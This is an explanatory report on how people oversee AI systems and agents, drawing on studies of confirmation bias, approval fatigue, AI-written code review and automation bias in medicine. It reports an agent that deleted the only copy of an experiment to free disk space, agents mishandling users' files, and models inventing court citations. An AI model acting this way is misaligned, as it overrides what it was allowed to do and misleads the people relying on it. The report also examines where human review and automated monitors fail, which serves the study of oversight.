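Lack of knowledge is only one reason why checking can be expensive. The reviewer may also have to gather evidence, for instance by reading the 60-page contract behind a summary. And some work has no single right answer, so the reviewer has to judge which of several defensible options is best. A broad system produces work of every kind, and the costs differ enormously:

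| Work | Knowing what is right | Gathering the evidence | Judgement still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checked by computer | Understanding the statement to be proved | A computer checks every step | Very little |
| Program with tests | Knowing what the program should do | Running the tests | Whether the tests cover enough cases |
| Legal brief | Legal training | Looking up and reading the cited cases | Whether the arguments serve the client |
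| Strategy memo | Often nobody knows yet | Repeating much of the research | Most of the decision |

A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a computer check each step. The reviewer then doesn't need to follow the proof, but still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it should. If a definition is subtly wrong, the computer will verify a proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

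Tests let a reviewer check a computer program without reading its code, but only for the cases they cover. A manager who can't read code can run a new payroll spreadsheet on last year's data and compare the totals with what the firm actually paid. This won't reveal a mistake in a situation that didn't come up last year. If the AI wrote both the program and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

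Some mistakes in a legal brief are harder to catch than others. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, points out that anyone can look up for free whether a cited case exists. Checking whether the case supports the argument takes a careful reading, and checking whether a later court overturned it usually takes a paid database. Only a lawyer who knows the client can tell that the brief concedes a point it should have contested. Even the strongest models sometimes make this last kind of mistake, according to research that Hicks cites.

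Checking a strategy memo can take as much work as writing it. The reviewer has to go through the spreadsheet and the interviews again to find out whether the memo recommends the right brand. A reviewer who doesn't can judge only how persuasive the memo is, which was a poor guide to whether the recommendation was right in the consulting experiment described earlier.

A broad AI system's work isn't always harder to check than a narrow system's. A radiologist knows what a tumour looks like but may need a biopsy to be sure of one, so a broad system that writes well-tested code could be easier to oversee than a narrow one that reads scans.

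### When explanations help

An assistant could explain its answers to help a reviewer check them, but an explanation saves the reviewer work only if checking it is easier than doing the task.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people in which a simulated AI suggested the way out of a maze. When the maze was hard and the explanation easy to check, explanations made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions. When the maze was easy, explanations made little difference, presumably because people could solve it themselves. A larger reward for right answers also reduced over-reliance.

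Explanations had the opposite effect in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal, Wu and colleagues. People judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. One plausible reason for the difference is that anyone can see when a route through a maze runs into a wall, but a wrong argument about a logic question can read as smoothly as a right one.

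A manager can check a contract summary that cites page numbers by turning to those pages, though the citations won't reveal a penalty clause that the summary left out. If an AI fluently explains why an expense is deductible, a manager who doesn't know the tax code has nothing to compare the explanation with.

### Confirmation bias in reviewers

The manager could also look the answer up, but this takes time, and people who have already seen the AI's answer may search in a way that favours it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe information that supports what one already thinks.

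*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people checked an AI's answers outside their own fields. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language), and each had two possible answers. The AI answered 75% of them correctly, and participants knew it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with an older OpenAI model, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but the model alone would have scored 75%. For each person, the model's initial answer was wrong on exactly one question, and 72 of the 192 ended up right on it, a detection rate of 37.5%. That rate overstates how many people caught the error themselves, because in 20 of the 72 conversations the model itself switched to the right answer. Participants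 also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 correct answers.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but the improvement in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

The second study gave people much more time and let them use the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question without other AI. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

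| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's answer | 74% |
| Freelancers with its answer and its checking list | 73% |
| Ten people with web search only | 73% |

After about 16 hours of research each, the freelancers were about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer unread. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, and this happened even in a second group who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any part of GPT-4's answer, even if that part didn't settle the question. For example, someone who confirms four true statements about a contract can become more confident in a fifth that is false.

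Research helped somewhat, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. It is also unclear how much confirmation bias lowered accuracy, because the ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer did no better on average. But two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers. With so few people, this may be luck or unusual skill, though it suggests that someone who started from the evidence could answer the questions.

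In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, people and a model did better together than either did alone. But when Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did worse on factual questions when they talked with the model for longer. Participants may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy works well for a manager who knows some things the assistant doesn't, but it gives no protection on questions the manager knows nothing about, and it helps less as models learn more.

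### Invented citations in court filings

People also miss errors that they could check in a minute. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about filings that contain material made up by AI, mostly references to cases that don't exist. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November, when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

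*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, describes in detail how three lawyers let five false citations from ChatGPT into two motions. Their firm, Butler Snow, filed the motions while defending a former head of the state's prison system.

A partner asked ChatGPT for cases to support two arguments and added the cases to the motions without looking them up. The lawyer who had drafted the motions checked the additions for grammar and typing errors, but didn't normally check citations that came from supervisors. A more senior partner skimmed one motion on a Sunday night and approved it within about 15 minutes, looking mainly at the facts and the headings because a colleague had already reviewed the rest. The opposing side noticed the false citations.

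All three lawyers knew how to check a citation. But the drafter and the senior partner didn't know that their colleague's citations came from ChatGPT, and they trusted them as they would any others from that colleague. The senior partner said that in over a decade of working together, the colleague had never before added a citation without validating it. In effect, they were reviewing a very reliable source and, like Bainbridge's plant operators, had stopped checking.

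The firm later hired outside lawyers, who checked more than 2,400 citations in its Alabama cases and found no more fabrications. Five in 2,400 is about one in 480, so at a minute per lookup, the firm would have needed eight hours of checking to find each false citation. The checking would still have been worthwhile, because the false citations led the judge to publicly reprimand all three lawyers, remove them from the case and refer them to the state bar. If the partner had marked the citations that came from AI, the firm could have checked only those, which would have taken far less time. The firm had emailed a warning in 2023 and required permission for such research, but these safeguards had not been enough.

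Some newer errors take longer to check. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, lists 16 invented quotations in one brief. Nearly all were attributed to real decisions, so a reviewer who only confirmed that the cases existed would have missed nearly all of them. The federal appeals court fined the lawyer $2,500. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), another court reprimanded a former government lawyer for filing an AI-drafted brief without verifying it. The brief contained made-up quotations and misstated rulings.

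In February, Elrod wrote that the problem was getting worse. Since then the number of new cases has fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, and Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. However, the database includes only errors that somebody noticed and a court wrote about. An invented case is much easier to notice than a real one that doesn't quite support the argument, so the falling count is weaker evidence about these subtler mistakes.

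AI tools built for legal research can also give false information, even when they retrieve real documents before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which such tools did so at rates of 17% to 33%. These tools are narrower than a general assistant, but their users can't assume they are reliable.

### Help from a second AI

A manager who can't check a tax answer could ask another AI to check it. This can work very well when the AI has something to check the answer against. In *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer found every planted defect once it could look up every line.

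Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, examined how much people and AI can correct each other on harder material. Their 1,886 questions came from nine sources and covered expert knowledge, factual research, long texts and signs of deception. More than 420 people without special expertise answered them, as did GPT-5-mini. On the 952 questions of the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer among the people was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers based on each side's confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance.

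People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing correctly between their answers would have brought accuracy to about 78%. It was hard to know when to choose the person's answer because the model was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at indicating whether it was right.

The researchers then gave people help on the questions where the model was least confident. One method showed them the model's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. But the help mostly improved their answers to questions the model had already got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. On questions the model had got wrong, it rose by only 5.3 points, which could be chance. The help was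 most useful when, like the explanations in the maze experiments, it left people less to check, for example by pointing to one possibility in a long text.

In the other method, the model split each question into smaller ones and passed the uncertain parts to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts, but on the deception questions every final answer was wrong. Given a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be misleading the user, the model wrote questions about the gardening advice but none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so nobody got to judge that. These results come from only 122 questions, and experts might have done better with either kind of help.

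GPT-4's lists of points to check in Recchia and colleagues' second study failed for a similar reason. An AI that can't identify why an answer is wrong is poorly equipped to direct someone else to the error. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

Using a different company's model to check the work helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

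Suppose the assistant makes 150 errors in 1,000 answers, and a second AI checks the answers and catches 80% of the errors it wouldn't make itself. If it would make none of these errors, 30 get through. If it would make half of them, it approves those 75 and misses 15 of the other 75, so 90 get through. The manager may also trust those 90 wrong answers more than before, since a second system has approved them.

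The best helper therefore draws on different evidence. People have some of their own. In one of Xu and colleagues' deception tests, they were better than the model at noticing attempts to manipulate someone, but worse at spotting technical threats. A simple, narrow program can also help. The free citation lookup that Hicks describes checks references against more than 18 million in a database of court records, so it doesn't depend on what any language model has learned. It would probably have exposed the false citations in the Alabama motions, but not the invented quotations in *Fletcher*, because those were attributed to real cases.

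## Approving the actions of general-purpose agents

So far the assistant has only produced text, and the office manager has decided what to do with it. If the firm connects it to the mailbox, the accounting software and the bank, and the manager asks it to chase unpaid invoices, the assistant becomes an agent. Before it reports back, it may search old messages, correct customers' records and send forty emails, and nobody can take back an email sent to the wrong customer.

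The manager could judge the agent by its results, but some harm doesn't show up in them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a software project and cleared the largest directory it could find. It finished the project and the test scored the run as solved, but that directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment. Reading the record afterwards would reveal the deletion too late. There can also be a lot to read. Software runs in that study averaged 28 steps, and the longest runs reached 200. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with agents.

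Many agents ask for permission before they act. Most of the evidence on how people handle these requests comes from programmers, whose agents ask to run commands, read files and go online.

### How small error rates add up

An agent can get nearly every step right and still fail most long tasks. If it gets a share *p* of steps wrong, and errors occur independently, the chance of completing *N* steps without an error is

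(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time. The chance falls below one half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes the same pattern as a half-life, where an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

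The 37% counts only flawless runs, but an agent can also succeed by repairing its errors. Across the 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, agents that made a mistake still solved the task 30.5% of the time. At that rate, 19 of the 63 flawed runs in every hundred would recover, and the agent would complete 56% of its tasks. An agent that repaired nine errors in ten would complete about 90%. But recovery depends on feedback. Software agents recovered largely because error messages and other signals from their environment revealed mistakes they had overlooked, whereas a bank transfer to the wrong supplier produces no error message.

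Errors aren't independent either. In the same study, a wrong step made the next one 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong, so errors cluster in the same runs. If 1% of all steps are still wrong, this much clustering raises the share of flawless runs only to about 40%. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) found a much larger departure from the formula. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single tasks, so the formula predicts that it would complete about 35% of 20-task chains, but it completed 72.7%. Part of this gap exists only because the test doesn't grade every intermediate result in a chain. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independence only as a useful baseline. It adds that long runs tend to go either fine or badly off course, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which.

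An agent that makes an error in 63% of its tasks is plainly unreliable, but a reviewer who must approve each step will see only about one bad request in a hundred, the same error rate as the narrow, reliable system in the invented example. Reviewing a broad, unreliable system step by step therefore creates the same attention problem as reviewing a narrow, reliable one. The ideal reviewer described earlier, with a *d′* of 3, misses 51% of errors at that error rate. If the agent corrects everything this reviewer catches, the share of tasks with no uncorrected error rises from 37% to 60%.

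### What people approve

Real reviewers may do much worse. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. Measuring how often reviewers catch dangerous commands requires planting one. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

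The testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that people in the field call approval fatigue. If reviewers caught errors at the same 13.6% rate, the share of 100-step tasks without an uncorrected error would rise only from 37% to 42%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a developer whose own files are at stake is probably more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support a change to its product, which now sends most actions to an automated check instead of asking the user. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. That figure doesn't count the harmless commands it also blocks, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes.

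Users were much less compliant when the agent presented a plan, and rejected 39% of them. Some of those rejections must have been matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure how often users detected problems. But users see a plan once, before the work starts, and know what they wanted, whereas permission requests come up dozens of times and may mean little to them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

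People approve fewer unsafe actions when the request explains the consequences. In the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and still approved 24% when they saw the fullest account of the consequences. They also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 86% instead of 92%. So some of what looks like fatigue is a lack of information.

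People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let the coding agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. After 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%, according to Blockchain News, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each step to intervening when something looks wrong. That is a reasonable way to stop an agent that is slowly heading in the wrong direction, but it can't prevent a deletion that takes a second. The higher interruption rate also doesn't prove that experienced users pay closer attention, because someone who has turned off approval requests can only object by interrupting.

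### What developers check instead

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about how they supervise coding agents. 63% checked the code against the requirements, and 56% read the changes line by line or file by file in a comparison view. Only 20% kept or audited a log of the agent's actions.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often did this, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, so the researchers adjusted for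 how much and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained. These figures are self-reported and come from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent work. They put effort into the plan, then often assumed that the agent had followed it, and they took passing tests as evidence that the code was right. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) likewise found that developers concentrate on the plan to save checking later. These findings are consistent with the more reassuring *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), in which experienced developers planned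 carefully and gave agents only a few tasks at a time. Developers can control the direction of the work while reading few of the agent's individual actions.

However, people who rely on passing tests can miss defects. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the supplied checks. They had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

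The experiment also provides some evidence on whether frequent errors keep a reviewer alert. Some tasks contained an obvious fault that made the checks fail. Overall, participants caught hidden defects about equally often before and after encountering an obvious one (39% and 40%). They caught 12 of 24 in tasks immediately after an obvious fault, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, so the finding needs replicating. If it holds up, a visible failure may make reviewers more alert for only the next task. Participants improved more between rounds, from 28% to 51%, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. Practice may explain some of that improvement, but telling reviewers about errors they missed looks more promising than exposing them to obvious ones.

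### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the difficulty gets worse with use, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument has four premises:

- People must supervise agents while they run, because nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance and a finished output may hide a harmful step.
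- This supervision takes more attention than people can sustain. The user has to pursue their own goal, judge each request as an expert would and keep track of a long, fast-moving plan.
- Relying on the agent reduces the practice that keeps a person's judgement and skills sharp.
- Developers who train or evaluate agents on users' approvals may end up rewarding whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim.

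The deleted experiment supports the first premise, although a backup or an automated block could have prevented that loss without a person watching. The second premise has the best evidence, including the Anthropic test, in which refusals fell over a session.

The evidence for the third premise comes mostly from people who used AI for work other than supervising agents, such as doctors, whose loss of skill the next section discusses. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that task is very different from supervising an agent. A study by Balepur and colleagues, which *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* summarises, is more relevant. Coding agents helped people complete a first task but left them with a poorer understanding of the code, and most of the advantage disappeared when they had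 to extend the code without the agent. Their poorer understanding of this code doesn't necessarily mean they had become worse programmers.

The paper offers a plausible mechanism for the fourth premise and some related findings, such as that people prefer and trust models that flatter them. It presents the feedback loop as a possibility and has no measurements of agents becoming easier to approve because their reviewers were tired.

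The slogan covers both fatigue, which sets in within a session and presumably lifts with rest, and loss of skill, which would build up over months. The evidence for fatigue is much stronger. Breaks and fewer requests reduce fatigue, but reviewers need regular work without AI to maintain their skills. Mitchell and colleagues recommend both measures, as well as planting errors, grouping related actions for review, and having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's.

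They answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent needs authorisation in the middle of a plan, and that agents change faster than people can adjust. Dissanayake and colleagues' results give this reply some support. Experience with agents made no difference to how many hidden defects people fixed, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. If skill is what catches errors, people who lost it would miss more of them.

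Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. Defenders of the argument partly agree, but they point out that people need attention to use an explanation and that no interface can make a tired reviewer less tired. The experiment with fuller permission requests suggests that interfaces can still help a good deal.

The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can train agents to do reliably what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, that laws already require oversight, and that agents trained on human ratings learn the raters' mistakes. A less ambitious alternative is to use an automated check for routine requests and have people review only plans and high-stakes actions. Mitchell and colleagues propose such checks too, but as a supplement to human review. The better the check, the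 fewer dangerous actions reach the person, who then, like Bainbridge's operator, has to watch for failures that rarely occur.

### Twice the output, with no more reversals

If review is this weak, a company that relies heavily on agents might end up with a lot of faulty code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. Output per developer, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code), roughly doubled within ten months, and by the end AI had written about 90% of the changes.

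| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes that a person reviewed with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before, yet the share that developers later reversed fell slightly.

This could mean review was still adequate. By the end, AI reviewed a larger share of the changes than people did, and it may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. Some of the earlier human review may also have been unnecessary. Reversals would surely have gone up if the company had begun shipping a lot of code that visibly broke things. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

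Developers reverse a faulty change only if somebody finds the error. Suppose 10% of changes contain an error and reviewers catch half of them, so 5% of changes go live with an error. If developers later find and reverse a fifth of those, the reversal rate is 1%. If reviewers instead catch only a quarter, 7.5% of changes go live with an error. Suppose developers then find and reverse only about 13% of those, because fewer people know the code. The reversal rate is still 1%, although 50% more changes went live with an error.

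Developers can also fix a faulty change instead of reversing it. At the level of AI use the company had reached by the end of the study, bug fixes per developer had grown an estimated 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. The data don't show whether those fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. In the two weeks after AI-written code went live, the developer responsible for it was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature, which is some evidence against a wave of new faults. The measures miss outages, security holes and hard-to-maintain code, so He and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a decline in quality.

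The results are therefore evidence against a flood of obvious errors, but they don't rule out errors that take longer to appear. They also come from a setting where mistakes are easier to undo, because a company can usually reverse a code change, but has to ask for its money back if an agent pays the wrong supplier. Review has thinned at other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code at 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted code, and 46% as many on other code, as they had written on code in early 2024.

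### Which burdens come from acting and which from breadth

These agents all take actions and cover a wide range of work, so their supervisors face two kinds of burden. Comparing a narrow system that acts with a broad one that only advises helps separate these burdens.

| Burden on the reviewer | Driverless taxi | Assistant that only advises | Comes mainly from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions come too fast to approve | Yes | No | Acting |
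| A mistake may be irreversible | Yes | Only if a person acts on it | Acting |
| Early errors spoil later steps | Yes, within a trip | Yes, within a long answer | Number of linked steps |
| Nobody can list in advance what it should and shouldn't do | Partly | Yes | Breadth |
| The reviewer may not know the subject | Seldom | Often | Breadth |
| Its record on one task says little about the next | Seldom | Yes | Breadth |

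A driverless taxi makes decisions too fast for anyone to approve them, so the operator has to establish beforehand that the car drives well enough. This is possible because the job changes little from trip to trip. The operator can also confine the car to certain streets and have it pull over when something goes wrong. Similarly, a firm with an automatic trading program can cap the size of orders and halt trading after a set loss. These limits may fail, and a fast program can lose a lot of money before anyone reacts, but the firm can specify much of the harm it wants to avoid with a few numbers.

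Such limits are harder to write for the office agent. Deleting a file, emailing a customer or paying an invoice may be right in one task and disastrous in another. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU's AI Act assumes systems with clear bounds and fairly stable risks, and that agents fit this assumption poorly. They describe how Anthropic had its Claude model run an office vending machine. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better in the company's offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation at the *Wall Street Journal*. The job was narrowly defined, but it involved open-ended dealings with people, and success with one group of customers did not reliably predict success with the next.

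The people who build and use an agent largely decide how much it may do without asking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not rise with capability. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes using the code that runs an agent to score its autonomy, based on its potential impact and the oversight it is under. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed gave their agents very different amounts of autonomy for similar work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning explained only 2%.

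The office manager's firm could therefore keep the same broad system and remove much of the burden that comes from the agent's actions. It could have the agent work on copies of files, save emails as drafts and put payments in a queue that the manager releases once a day. The manager would then have one list to check, and time to check it, instead of forty interruptions. But the manager would still need to know whether each payment is due and whether the agent has applied the right tax.

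## What studies of people working with AI show, chiefly in medicine

People check an AI system's work to get a better result than the AI would produce alone. Researchers have studied many kinds of task to see whether this works. Medicine is especially useful for comparing narrow and broad AI, because doctors use both narrow programs that read images and general-purpose chatbots.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people performed alone, with AI, and against the AI working alone. Together, the experiments gave 370 comparisons. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64, where *g* is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations). But they did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better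 (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

When people alone did better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People who were 81% accurate at identifying birds on their own reached 90% with its help. People who were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews reached only 69%, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

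If this pattern holds, a person who reviews a narrow system that outperforms them will usually make its answers less accurate. The office manager will usually make the assistant's tax answers less accurate too, but may well improve its letters to customers the manager knows.

People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), but slightly better when creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. This seems to favour general-purpose assistants, which do a lot of creative work. However, a better document may still contain errors that its author missed. In the consulting experiment described earlier, AI raised the graders' ratings even when the recommendation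 was wrong.

Later evidence is mixed on whether the shortfall persists. Recchia and colleagues note that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a shortfall again in a separate, newer set of 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

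The 2024 analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, much of it built for one task, while the 2026 analysis covered generative models, which are often general-purpose. The intervals for the two shortfalls, −0.23 and −0.35, overlap widely, so the comparison does not clearly show that broader AI makes teams perform better or worse.

It also doesn't show how often people missed the AI's errors. A team can do worse than the AI alone by accepting its wrong answers or by rejecting its right ones, and *g* doesn't distinguish the two. The recruiters with the 85% accurate AI, for example, seem to have lost more by rejecting good advice than by following bad advice. To measure missed errors, researchers have to record what people do when the AI is wrong.

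### Planted errors in medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

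| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Long | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't include readings made without a suggestion, so some of the gap between radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions may be because the right ones helped.

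*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the AI was simulated. The AI's error rate was also very high, at 30% of suggestions, and the least experienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time overall. If only 1% of suggestions were wrong and the radiologists responded in the same way, they would be right about 79% of the time. The low-prevalence effect suggests that they would catch an even smaller share of errors when errors are that rare, but they would still be right about 79% of the time if they caught none.

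A wrong suggestion can also make people look less closely. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which radiologists typically detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly marked the images as clear. They also fixed their gaze on those cases less often and for less time. This resembles the failure to look that Jovchevski and colleagues call weak automation bias.

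False alarms can mislead people too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. Because this study included readings without AI, it shows more directly than the mammography experiment that the advice changed readers' judgments, though it had very few readers at each level of experience.

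Warning people that an AI system is unreliable may not help much. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after such a warning.

### Natural errors in screening and pathology

The Swedish MASAI trial measured what happened to women when radiologists used a real AI system that made its own mistakes. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the program scored each woman's mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. In the other group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

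Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds the counts of interval cancers:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
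| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University also reports that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The trial met its goal of showing that AI-supported screening was not more than 20% worse on interval cancers. It found 12% fewer of them, which the university reported in its headline as fewer missed cancers, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more.

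The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The percentages imply that screening caught about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 versus 262), while only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have stayed hidden until the next screening, or might never have caused symptoms.

The MASAI trial is good evidence that using a reliable narrow system doesn't make the overall result worse. One radiologist instead of two read most women's mammograms, and the results were still at least about as good. If that radiologist became complacent, the program's help made up for it. The results can't show whether radiologists did become complacent, because they don't include the share of the program's errors that radiologists caught.

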